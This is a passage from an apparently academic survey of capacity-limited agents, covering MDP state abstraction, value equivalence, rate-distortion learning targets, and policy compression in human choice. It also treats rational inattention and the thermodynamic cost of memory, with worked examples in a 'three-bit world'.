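Castro, Panangaden and Precup's *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) attributes the definition of bisimulation for MDPs to Givan and colleagues (2003). An earlier algorithm, from Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), starts from any grouping of states and finds the coarsest refinement in which, for each action, all states in a group have the same chance of entering each other group. In the three-bit world, grouping states by their rewards separates the two seasons and already meets this condition, so the algorithm reduces the eight states to two.

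The coarser rules can mislead an agent that plans or learns with the merged states. Suppose a corridor has two doors, each leading to a room with a box. Opening the box is the best action in both rooms, but the reward is 1 in the first room and 0.2 in the second. Going through the second door also gives a reward of 0.1. An agent that merges the rooms because they have the same best action still acts correctly inside them. In the corridor, however, its model has both doors leading to the same state, so the agent chooses the second door for the extra 0.1 and receives a total of 0.3 instead of 1.

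Merging only states with equal action values would keep the rooms separate, but it would still merge some states that differ in important ways. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.9 now and a reward of 1 at the next step have the same value, so states that differ only in which of these rewards they offer would be merged. The agent then can't tell when the reward will arrive, which matters if its discount factor later changes.

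### How much a merged model can lose

Finding an exact abstraction may take as much work as it saves. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that exact methods often require the agent to solve for optimal behavior first. Approximate methods merge states that are merely similar, so a designer can choose how much to compress. But Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest MDP within a given error of the original is NP-hard.

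They also argue for measuring a model's error by adding up the errors in its transition probabilities instead of taking the largest one. Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with probability 0.001, but the model gives half of them 0.002 and the other half zero. No single probability is off by more than 0.001, yet the model puts half the total probability in the wrong place.

The simulation lemma, a standard result, turns such errors into a limit on lost reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model has the rewards right, and the errors in its transition probabilities add up to at most ε for each state and action. At each step, the misplaced probability changes the estimated value by at most γε/(2(1 − γ)), because at most ε/2 of the probability is in the wrong place and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ). Adding up these errors over all later steps divides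 by 1 − γ again, so the model misjudges any policy by at most

γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.45. An agent that follows the model's best policy can lose up to twice as much, 0.9 out of a possible 10, because the model's value estimate may be too high for that policy and too low for the actual best one.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) gives a similar bound for merging states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε. The loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2, a fifth of the maximum value of 10. For the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, twice the maximum value of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

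The bound is loose because it does not depend on the gap in value between the best action and the next best. With γ = 0.9, merging states can shift the estimated action values by at most ε/(1 − γ) = 0.1. Such errors could make the agent choose an action that is worse by up to 0.2, and the bound is calculated as if this happened at every step. But in the three-bit world the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 9, so errors of 0.1 never change the choice, and the actual loss is zero.

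### Value equivalence

If small errors matter only when they change decisions, an agent with limited capacity could build its model around the calculations it uses to decide. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) make this precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A Bellman update takes a policy and a function v that estimates the value of each state, and computes the expected next reward plus a discount factor γ times the expected value of v at the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A model therefore needs to get only these expected values right, and many different models can do that.

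In the three-bit world, if the agent can see the season before acting, every state has an optimal value of 10, so the expected value after any action is 10 whatever the transition probabilities are. A model in which the season changes at every step is therefore value equivalent to the true one for the optimal value function, and an agent that uses it acts perfectly. But if the agent later has to act from memory, the same model makes it choose the wrong action 90% of the time.

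Adding more functions and policies rules out more models. Only the true model remains once the functions are varied enough to determine the probability of every next state and the policies are varied enough to distinguish the actions. Choosing these sets therefore plays the same role as choosing a distortion function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that classical methods build models without regard to how the agent will use them, so the models may include irrelevant aspects of the environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and video games using a model trained for planning.

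### Deciding how much to learn

Value equivalence compares existing models, but an agent in an unfamiliar world also has to decide how much to learn. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, treat this as a rate-distortion problem with the environment as the source. An agent that starts out uncertain about its environment E needs H(E) bits to identify it, which may be infinite. Their example is a phone learning to play Go, a task that could be far easier if much weaker play were acceptable.

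A learning target χ is what the agent tries to learn instead of the whole environment E, such as a simplified MDP or a good enough action. Learning it takes I(E;χ) bits, and its distortion is the performance the agent gives up by aiming for it. If the agent tolerates a loss of D, the best target is the one that requires the fewest bits while keeping distortion at or below D. The agent's remaining uncertainty about the environment changes as it learns, so it can recompute the target along the way.

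*Deciding What to Learn* (2021) introduced the method for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. The algorithm draws plausible environments from the agent's beliefs and uses the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find a decision rule that maximizes expected reward minus λ times the information it uses. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated it with three actions whose expected rewards were −1, 0 and 1. With λ below 0.1, the agent explored much as an unlimited learner would. As λ rose, it gave up the worst action first and then the middle one. With λ above 10, its choices became nearly random. This randomness probably comes from stopping the algorithm after a limited number of rounds, because always choosing the best-looking action would also use no information and would earn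 more reward.

For MDPs, Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, review a limit on regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start. Over K episodes of H steps each, the expected regret is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D.

Here R(D) is the rate-distortion function, with distortion measured as the largest squared error in any optimal action value. The constant Γ limits how much regret the agent incurs for each bit it learns. If the agent can acquire only R bits, the bound becomes √(Γ K R) + 2K(H + 1)√D(R), where D(R) is the lowest distortion achievable with R bits.

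The first term is the loss while learning, and the second is the permanent loss from using a simplified model as the learning target. The proof in *Deciding What to Model* (2022) separates them by first comparing the agent's policy with the best policy in the simplified MDP. It then adds the errors from replacing the real MDP with the simplified one.

To see how the two terms trade off, suppose Γ = 1, H = 10, and an exact model takes 10,000 bits, but 100 bits are enough for D = 0.0001, which corresponds to errors of about 0.01 in the action values. After 100 episodes, the bound is 1,000 for the exact model and 122 for the simplified one. After a million episodes, it is 100,000 for the exact model and 230,000 for the simplified one. An agent should therefore aim for the simpler model if it will run for few episodes, and eventually refine that model if it will run for many. These bounds count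 the information the agent acquires from its environment, but not the computation needed to find the target, which could be a much tighter constraint.

### Broad competence requires a detailed model

Value equivalence and learning targets let an agent omit from its model whatever its task doesn't require. An agent that must handle many different tasks can omit much less. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They present it as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior doesn't need an internal one.

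Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability of success. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

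√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In this method, the agent chooses between two bets about what happens if it returns to state s and takes action a 100 times. The first bet succeeds if the action leads to s′ at most r times, and the second succeeds if it does so more than r times. The agent's next action shows which bet it is pursuing. If the true probability is 0.9, a perfect agent prefers the second bet up to r = 89 and the first from r = 90, so the value of r at which it switches gives an estimate of the probability. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

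The table gives the guaranteed accuracy for an agent with no failures beyond the unavoidable ones (δ = 0).

| Goal depth | Largest error when P = 0.9 | Largest error when P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.134 | 0.044 |
| 101 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| 10,001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error bound grows by only a factor of 1.4. But tight bounds for rare events require very deep goals. Even at a depth of 101, the error bound for an event with probability 0.01 is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent could still treat the event as impossible.

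The argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals achieved at the next step, its policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, and the same action can be best whether it usually works or usually fails.

Another experiment tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered model. The model's average error still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the depth at which the agent's average performance remained good.

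Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning that every training method that produces one must also teach it a world model. This follows if "general" means competent at their goals and having a model means that someone could compute one from the agent's policy. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent consults the model when it plans. Still, their result is stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the same claim. That theorem establishes only that a certain kind of controller responds to each state in a fixed way, which is true even of a controller that always takes the same action.

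The theorem is compatible with value equivalence because the two results assume different sets of tasks. An agent rewarded only for matching the season can ignore the light, but one that must also judge whether the light will change more than r times in 100 steps has to know how often it changes. Even under the theorem, how much the agent must model depends on how detailed its goals are. If every goal concerned only the season, which is a Markov process by itself, the theorem would apply to a two-state world containing only the season, and the agent could still omit the light and the coin.

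The theorem therefore limits how competent an agent with limited storage can be. Each time the goal depth quadruples, the guaranteed error halves, so the policy must contain about one more bit for each transition probability. An agent without room for those bits will fail at some of the goals. If the world is much larger than the agent, the agent can be competent at deep goals about a few coarse variables or at shallow goals about many, but not at deep goals about many.

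### Recovering a model from action values

Many learning programs store action values without storing transition probabilities. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, ask when those values determine the probabilities. Action values for a single goal often don't. In a maze with one exit, they show how far from the exit each move leaves the agent, but not which of several equally distant squares it reaches.

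A second goal can settle the question. In the three-bit world, matching the season gives every state a value of 10, so it reveals nothing about how the season changes. Suppose the agent also learns values for a goal that pays 1 whenever the next season is 1. With γ = 0.9, moving to season 1 is worth 6.79, including the immediate reward, and moving to season 0 is worth 3.21. The action value in season 1 is 6.43. The probability p that the season repeats must therefore satisfy

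6.79p + 3.21(1 − p) = 6.43,

which gives p = 0.9.

Each further goal adds another equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that if every action has a single certain outcome, one goal is enough for almost all reward functions. If any state can follow any other at random, the agent generally needs as many goals as there are states. If at most N states can follow each action, N − 1 goals are enough when the observer knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 otherwise. Errors in the action values carry over to the recovered probabilities and can become much larger if the goals are nearly redundant.

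In experiments, recovering a model from a few goals worked better than this theory guarantees. Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to four positions. The recovered model predicted the arm's motion with a normalized squared error of 0.00012, although the error in the action values was 0.57. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were nearly optimal for new goals, including reaching a target velocity. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also gave more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

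It is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from the agent. When the agent's values don't determine a unique model, the result also depends on the recovery method's starting point and, presumably, the design of the network it fits. In a second experiment, the models recovered from agents trained on a car's position and from agents trained on its velocity were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents with different objectives can encode similar models, but the shared error could also come from the recovery method. The correlation with performance suggests that the agent's values matter, but it doesn't separate their contribution from the method's.

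### When a language model must lose information

A language model is trained to predict the next token of text, so the distinctions it needs depend on its training text. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) considers a model that may merge several states of the world, giving the same predictions for all of them. Its lowest achievable loss is the unavoidable uncertainty about the next token plus an excess, which is the information about the token lost by merging states. The excess is zero only if merged states give the same next-token probabilities in almost every training context. If every model in a class must merge some states that the training text distinguishes, they all have a positive excess and the class is necessarily lossy.

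Suppose each training text about the three-bit world asks for either the next season or the next light, and the model can keep only one of the two present values. Dropping the season adds 0.531 bits to the loss on each season question, and dropping the light adds 0.919 bits on each light question. Keeping the season therefore gives a lower loss only if more than 63% of the questions are about it. With fewer, training favors keeping the light, even if users will later ask only about the season.

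Dalla Riva proves that no prompt can make a model with fixed weights distinguish two states if it gives identical predictions for them in every context and the text describing each state stays the same. Further training can restore the distinction because it changes the weights.

The result describes the lowest possible loss, which ordinary training may not reach. Dalla Riva checked the formulas on small transformers with short contexts, using translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. He treated the language of the text as the state of the world, so he could list every state and compute the excess exactly. Nobody can list the relevant states of the world for a large commercial model, so researchers can only estimate which ones it merges from samples of prompts.

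## Testing capacity-limited models against human behaviour

A theory of how an agent with limited capacity ought to choose also predicts which mistakes it will make, and researchers can compare those mistakes with the ones people make. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe a procedure for doing this:

1. State the problem the mind has to solve and what a perfect solution would be.
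2. Propose which operations the mind can perform, what each one costs in time or effort, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Among the strategies the mind can carry out, find the one with the highest expected value minus expected cost.
4. Compare its predictions with people's behavior.
5. If they disagree, revise the assumed problem or costs and derive the strategy again. Stop when the assumptions are realistic enough.

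Suppose a person in the three-bit world remembers the last season and must act before seeing the next. They can't calculate with the 0.9 probability of a repeat, but they can imagine the next season, and 90% of the time they imagine a repeat. If they act on one imagined season, they are right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Imagining three and going with the majority raises this to 87.8% but takes three times as long. Imagining one season earns the most reward per unit of time if the rest of the trial takes between about 1.6 and 27 times as long as imagining it. If the rest of the trial is shorter than that, guessing earns more.

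The analysis therefore predicts that this person will bet on a repeat 90% of the time, although always betting on it would win more often. Lieder and Griffiths report that people and other animals do something similar when they choose repeatedly between two uncertain rewards, picking each option about as often as it yields a reward. Lieder and Griffiths also cite Vul and colleagues (2014) on how many such mental simulations a limited agent should run.

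Herbert Simon's satisficing is the strategy of taking the first option that is good enough. Arumugam and colleagues contrast it with resource-rational analysis, which looks for an optimal policy within the agent's limits. The two can coincide, since Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that satisficing is the best strategy for some problems in which information is costly.

### The choice rule of policy compression

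The person in this example has too little time to compute. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, instead study a limit on how much information an agent's actions can carry about the state. They call the mutual information between state and action the policy complexity, which is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every state. A policy with low complexity can still take a long time to find, as when someone spends an hour planning a drive and decides to stay on one road.

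Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, P(a) the overall frequency of that action, and Q(s,a) its expected reward. If each unit of information costs 1/β, the agent maximizes

Σ P(s) π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − (1/β) ln(π(a|s)/P(a))],

summed over states and actions. With P(a) held fixed, the total is highest when the bracket has the same value for every action in a given state. Otherwise, moving a little probability to the action with the higher value would raise the total. Setting the bracket equal to a constant gives the choice rule

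π(a|s) ∝ P(a) e^(βQ(s,a)).

P(a) also has to match the frequencies that the policy produces, so a researcher calculates the two in turn, as in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

The agent now sees the season before it acts, and receives a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. If the seasons are equally common, it chooses correctly with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). An accuracy of 90% corresponds to β = ln 9, or about 2.2, and takes 0.531 bits, as before.

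The errors are more informative when one season is more common. The table assumes that the common season occurs 70% of the time and compares the rule with softmax, a standard choice rule that leaves out P(a).

| β | Policy complexity (bits) | Correct in common season | Correct in rare season | Ordinary softmax, either season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 97% | 16% | 73% |
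| 2.2 | 0.41 | 96% | 75% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 99% | 96% | 98% |

An agent with little capacity perseverates, meaning that it repeats its usual action even when the state calls for another. Below β = 0.85, it always takes its usual action. Perseverating saves information. At β = 2.2, the agent's rule and the softmax are both right 90% of the time on average, but the softmax needs more information (0.46 bits).

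Unusual actions should also take longer to choose. Lai and Gershman compare choosing an action to reading a code at a constant number of bits per second, so they expect response time to increase with log(π(a|s)/P(a)). At β = 2.2, this log ratio is 1.58 bits for the right action in the rare season and 0.36 bits in the common one, so the agent should respond more slowly in the rare season even when it is correct.

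### Experiments on learning and choice

Early tests of policy compression reanalyzed data from published experiments. In one dataset, of 91 people learning by trial and error, people's average rewards correlated at 0.91 with the best rewards possible at their policy complexity. In another, of 1,000 people playing an online game, the correlation was 0.96. The theory also gives ln P(a) a weight of exactly 1, and about nine in ten of the estimated weights lay between 0.5 and 1.5. But people with the simplest policies fell furthest below the optimum.

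Lai and Gershman instead designed three tasks to bring out the predicted errors. They recruited 200 people online to learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. Participants earned more the more often they responded correctly. Each task had a control condition with the same average and maximum reward. The table gives the size of each bias as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

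| Change from the control condition | Predicted bias | Size of bias |
|---|---|---|
| One image appears in 60% of trials instead of a third | Pressing that image's key for the other two images | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| One key is correct for all three images, and two images also have a second correct key | Preferring the shared key for those two images | 0.31 and 0.34 |
| People have one second to respond instead of two (two images share a key in both conditions) | Pressing the shared key for the third image | 0.32 |

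In the first two tasks, people favored one key over another with the same reward. A standard learning model and a model that adds working memory both predict no such preference, so these results are good evidence that the overall frequency of an action influences choice, though the effects are small. Time pressure lowered policy complexity by 0.50 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence against the rival models, which have no mechanism for time pressure. Several versions of policy compression fitted the data about equally well, and Lai and Gershman chose among them by comparing patterns of learning.

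In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) gave 75 people a larger set of actions, including a safe one that earned 0.2 per trial on average. When people had longer to respond, they used more complex policies, took the safe action less often and earned more. Individuals also responded more slowly when their policies were more complex, as the theory predicts. The number of different actions they used had a small additional effect on response time, but this effect was no longer statistically significant with a different method of counting actions.

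Most people came fairly close to the best reward possible for their policy complexity, but 13 of the 75 earned less than they would have by always taking the safe action. A limit on transmission alone doesn't explain this behavior. Liu and Gershman suggest that these 13 people had learned the actions' values poorly, and show in simulations that noisy values can produce such results.

### Perception and planning

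An exponential rule also appears in models of perception. *Rate–distortion theory and human perception* (Chris R. Sims, 2016) treats perception as keeping the loss from errors low when transmission capacity is limited. Sims uses this to explain results from visual working memory and from absolute identification, in which people say which of a set of stimuli they just saw or heard.

Two years later, Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, applied the idea to a pattern that the psychologist Roger Shepard had described. The more different two stimuli seem, the less people generalize from one to the other, and the decline is exponential. Shepard's measure of generalization between stimuli i and j is

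√(p_ij p_ji / (p_ii p_jj)),

where p_ij is the probability of responding to i as if it were j. In an optimal channel, p_ij is proportional to q_j e^(−s·d_ij), where q_j is the overall frequency of response j and d_ij is the cost of the confusion. If correct responses cost nothing, the frequencies and the scaling constants cancel, leaving e^(−s(d_ij + d_ji)/2). Generalization therefore declines exponentially with the cost of confusing the stimuli, however common each one is.

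The decline is exponential in perceived distance only if cost is proportional to that distance. If cost grows with the square of the distance, the same formula gives a bell-shaped curve. The exponential pattern is well supported, including by some 600,000 human judgments about natural images, but this evidence doesn't establish that limited capacity is the cause. *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception* (Frank, 2018) derives the same pattern without a capacity limit, from the requirement that certain changes of measurement scale make no difference. *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding* (Fang and Sims, 2025) adds efficient coding to a model of reward learning to explain how people generalize to new situations.

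Planning requires people to choose which parts of the world to represent. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) asked people to find their way through mazes and then report how aware they had been of each obstacle. In their model, the planner picks the set of obstacles that maximizes the value of the resulting plan minus a penalty for each obstacle included. Suppose the planner loses 1 point for each step and 1 for each represented obstacle. It should then represent a wall that would force a six-step detour if overlooked, but not a wall in a far corner. People broadly followed this pattern, reporting more awareness of the obstacles that mattered to a good plan. Such reports are indirect evidence, however, because people may remember an obstacle for reasons unrelated to planning.

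### Rational inattention in economics

The economist Christopher A. Sims (not Chris R. Sims) proposed in 2003 that people allocate limited attention optimally, with attention measured as mutual information. Lieder and Griffiths say this could explain why people's reactions to financial news are delayed, random and abrupt. For example, a shopper may keep spending as their bank balance falls because they haven't looked at it, even though they could check it for free.

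Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that rational inattention, with a penalty proportional to mutual information, leads to the same choice rule as policy compression. Economists call this rule a logit model in which each option is also weighted by how often it is chosen overall. Under rational inattention, adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, whereas in an ordinary logit model it makes every existing option less likely.

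For example, suppose the rare season occurs 25% of the time and β is 2. Option A pays 1 in the rare season and nothing otherwise, while option B always pays 0.5. The agent would gain too little from finding out the season to justify the information it would have to process, so it always takes B. Now add option C, which pays 5 in the common season and loses 5 in the rare one. Finding out the season is now worthwhile. The agent takes C in the common season and A in the rare one, so it now chooses A about 25% of the time.

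Two other predictions test the mutual-information cost more directly. If 90% accuracy is optimal in the equal-season example, doubling the reward should raise the odds of a correct choice from 9:1 to 81:1, an accuracy of 98.8%. The cost should also depend only on probabilities, so distinguishing 49 red dots from 51 should be no harder than distinguishing 10 from 90. Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh tested predictions of this kind in laboratory experiments published in 2023. People were more attentive when the stakes were higher, but their responses did not fit a cost proportional to mutual information. A more flexible cost, which allowed some states to be harder to tell apart than others, fitted better. These results support rational inattention in general but count against its most common formula for the cost.

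Xavier Gabaix's sparse max model (2014) addresses people's tendency to ignore most variables completely. The agent decides how much attention each variable deserves, based on how much it varies, how much it affects the choice and how much effort attention takes. The agent then replaces ignored variables with default values and chooses the best action in this simplified world. Lieder and Griffiths report that the model predicts people's choices better than expected utility theory, which assumes unlimited capacity.

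*Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) applies the exponential rule to consumer demand. The consumer chooses at random among bundles of goods, favoring better ones. Bhandari is right that this consumer approaches a perfectly rational one as β grows. Bhandari also claims to recover the textbook substitution matrix, which describes how purchases respond to prices when the consumer is compensated for the change in purchasing power. But the matrix in the paper's numerical example is not the textbook one. It implies that raising all prices in the same proportion would reduce compensated purchases of both goods, whereas in textbook theory they would not change.

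### The cost of finding the best strategy

Finding the best shortcut, like designing a compressed memory, can take more computation than it saves, so an agent with little computing capacity may be unable to find its resource-rational strategy.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely have to solve this problem themselves, because evolution, development and learning have already solved it for most decisions. They also weaken the standard by requiring a strategy to be the best only given the information people have gained from experience and evolution. They expect even this to hold only approximately.

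The reply is convincing for decisions that people and their ancestors have faced many times, but less so for a new laboratory task. Policy compression has an advantage here because people can estimate how often they take each action by tracking their recent choices. Liu and Gershman's results suggest that many people adjust quickly. Among the 62 participants who did reasonably well, those who had learned more accurately in training used more of the available actions in the test, with a correlation of 0.91. The relationship was not significant among the 13 who did badly.

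### Whether the costs can fit any behavior

The choice rule can fit almost any behavior if a researcher is free to choose the values. Take any policy that gives every action some chance in every state, and suppose that each action is worth

Q(s,a) = (1/β) ln(π(a|s)/P(a)).

Substituting this into the rule gives the same policy, so the behavior is optimal for those values. The rule makes testable predictions only if the researcher fixes the values independently, as Lai and Gershman did by paying people for correct responses.

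Researchers can also adjust a model's assumed penalties after seeing the data. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people judge, for example, whether more dots are moving left or right. Bogacz and colleagues (2006) calculated how much evidence people should gather before answering if they are to earn the most reward per second. People gather more than this, so the prediction failed. A researcher could make the model fit these results by assuming that people especially dislike making mistakes, which the fifth step of the procedure allows. The revised model would need to pass a new test, such as predicting how people respond to a different penalty for errors.

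Lieder and Griffiths answer that resource rationality is a method for turning assumptions into precise models, and that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They also allow an analysis to conclude that people fall well short of the optimum, provided that the researcher has made a reasonable effort to model the constraints. In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) objects that they sometimes go from recommending the method to claiming that people are resource-rational. Rahnev is right to separate the method from the claim. A researcher who revises the costs until the model fits has found costs that would make the behavior optimal, but needs other evidence that people face those costs.

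Whether a behaviour counts as optimal for an agent of limited capacity depends on which limits the researcher treats as fixed. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) fitted a learning model to the animals' choices and then varied its tendency to repeat actions, known as perseveration. The mice's own level of perseveration earned close to the most reward possible, given how weakly they responded to rewards. But when the researchers improved the model's reward learning, perseveration gave no further benefit. Perseveration is therefore nearly optimal if the weak reward learning is an unavoidable limit, but a flaw if the mice could have learned better. Independent measurements of the resources, such as energy, that learning and memory use would help to settle whether the limit is unavoidable.

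## What memory costs in energy

Physics sets a minimum on the energy an agent needs to keep its memory up to date. According to Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy cannot fall. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has one bit of entropy, and resetting it to 0 reduces that entropy to zero. The surroundings must therefore gain at least one bit of entropy, which they receive as heat.

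Computation that can be run backwards has no such minimum. Shettell and Auffèves (2026) point out in *Entropic Efficiency of Bayesian Inference Protocols* that an agent could in principle apply Bayes' rule reversibly. The unavoidable heat comes from clearing the memory for the next measurement. Erasing correlated records together can release less heat than erasing them separately. For example, ten perfect records of the same bit have a joint entropy of only one bit, so erasing them together can release a tenth as much heat.

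### Dissipation and unpredictive memory

An agent that tracks a changing world has to keep replacing old memories. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, calculate how much energy this wastes. Their system could be as simple as a protein molecule. Its energy E(s, x) depends on its own state s and on an outside signal x, and each time step has two parts:

1. The signal changes from x_t to x_(t+1) while the system stays in state s_t. This does work on the system equal to E(s_t, x_(t+1)) − E(s_t, x_t).
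2. The system responds by moving to a new state, and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

The system's memory, I_mem, is the mutual information between its state and the present signal. Its predictive power, I_pred, is the mutual information between the same state and the next signal. Both are measured in nats, the unit of information based on the natural logarithm. One bit is 0.693 nats.

The dissipated work is the work done minus the increase in free energy, which is the energy that could still be turned back into work. Free energy equals the average energy minus kT times H(s|x), the uncertainty about the system's state given the signal. In the first part of the step, the average energy rises by exactly the work done, so these two terms cancel and only the entropies remain:

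W_diss = kT [H(s_t|x_(t+1)) − H(s_t|x_t)] = kT (I_mem − I_pred).

The second equality holds because each conditional entropy is H(s_t) minus the corresponding mutual information. Before the signal changes, the system's state is correlated with it, and one could use that correlation to extract work. Afterwards, only the part of the correlation that also applies to the new signal remains.

The signal can have any statistics, but the system must not influence it. The derivation also assumes that the system starts in equilibrium with surroundings at a constant temperature, and that its next state depends only on its present state and the signal. The formula covers only the first part of each step. The second part usually dissipates additional energy, so the total over a run is at least kT times the sum of I_mem − I_pred.

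Still and colleagues use this result to refine Landauer's principle. If a device also erases information, the heat it releases is at least kT times the sum of the information erased and its total unpredictive memory. The device can therefore reach Landauer's minimum only if all the information it stores about the signal is predictive.

In the three-bit world, suppose the agent keeps an exact copy of one variable and updates it at every step.

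| Memory | I_mem (nats) | I_pred (nats) | Work dissipated per step | Rewarded action chosen from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 kT | 50% |
| Season | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 kT | 90% |
| Light | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.056 kT | 50% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Remembering the light wastes less energy than remembering either of the other two variables, but it doesn't help the agent earn reward. Keeping no memory wastes even less. Minimizing dissipation therefore gives an agent no reason to remember anything, so the benefit of memory has to come from something other than lower dissipation.

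An agent can also save energy by remembering the season less accurately. An agent whose copy of the season is wrong 11% of the time dissipates only 0.137 kT per step and still chooses the rewarded action 81% of the time.

Using less storage doesn't always reduce dissipation. In the AABB cycle discussed earlier, a one-bit copy of the present symbol is useless for prediction and dissipates 0.693 kT per step, while a two-bit record of the position in the cycle dissipates nothing when the signal changes.

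### Finite models that write and read patterns

*The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (Garner, 2021) applies Landauer's principle to machines with limited memory that process a sequence a few symbols at a time. One kind, a generator, writes a sequence with chosen statistics onto a tape of random symbols. Part of the work this takes makes the tape more orderly, and another machine can recover that work later. The rest is dissipated, and it is at least kT times the information about the past that the generator discards and that never appears in its later output.

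A generator that writes the seasons of the three-bit world one at a time must remember the last season to choose the next one with the right probabilities. When it replaces the old season with the new one in its memory, the tape section that holds the old season has already moved out of reach. The new season leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the old one, so the generator dissipates at least 0.325 kT, the same minimum as for an exact copy of the season in the table.

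The generator can avoid this loss by choosing each season one step before writing it. Its memory then holds the season it is about to write on the tape, so it can use the tape to clear its memory reversibly. Garner proves that a long enough delay between choosing and writing makes the loss zero, or as close to zero as desired, for any process with a finite number of causal states.

This method doesn't help an agent that has to predict an outside world, because the agent would need to know each observation before it happened. For a machine that reads a sequence without changing it and keeps all the predictive information, Garner's one-step minimum agrees with the result of Still and colleagues.

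The earlier *Thermodynamics of complexity and pattern manipulation* (Garner, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) shows that, among generators that don't choose their output in advance, the one with the smallest memory, which stores only the causal states, dissipates the least. Its remaining loss comes from the difference between statistical complexity and predictive information. In the three-bit world, this difference is 0.55 bits, or 0.381 kT per step, which is the sum of the figures for the season and the light. A generator that also remembered the last coin toss would dissipate another 0.693 kT for no benefit.

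### When memory can pay for itself

Still (2017), in *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations*, asks which memory lets a machine extract the most work. Her main example is Leo Szilard's engine, a box containing a single gas particle. An observer inserts a partition in the middle, notes which side the particle is on and lets the particle push the partition towards the empty side. This yields at most kT ln 2 of work.

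Creating the memory takes energy of at least kT times the information it contains about the measurement. The observer can recover at most kT times the information it contains about the relevant variable, here the side the particle is on. If the observer records which third of the box the particle is in, creating the memory takes at least kT ln 3, or 1.099 kT. A third of the time the particle is in the middle, and the observer can't tell from the record which side is empty. The observer therefore recovers at most two-thirds of kT ln 2, or 0.462 kT, and loses at least 0.637 kT.

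At a single temperature, the observer can at best break even. The memory can yield a net gain if the observer creates it at a low temperature T and extracts work at a higher temperature T′, as long as the heat doesn't destroy the memory. The net work is then at most

kT′ I(Y;Z) − kT I(X;Z),

where X is the measurement, Y the relevant variable and Z the memory. Maximizing this is the information bottleneck problem with β = T′/T, so the trade-off that a designer would otherwise choose by hand becomes a ratio of temperatures.

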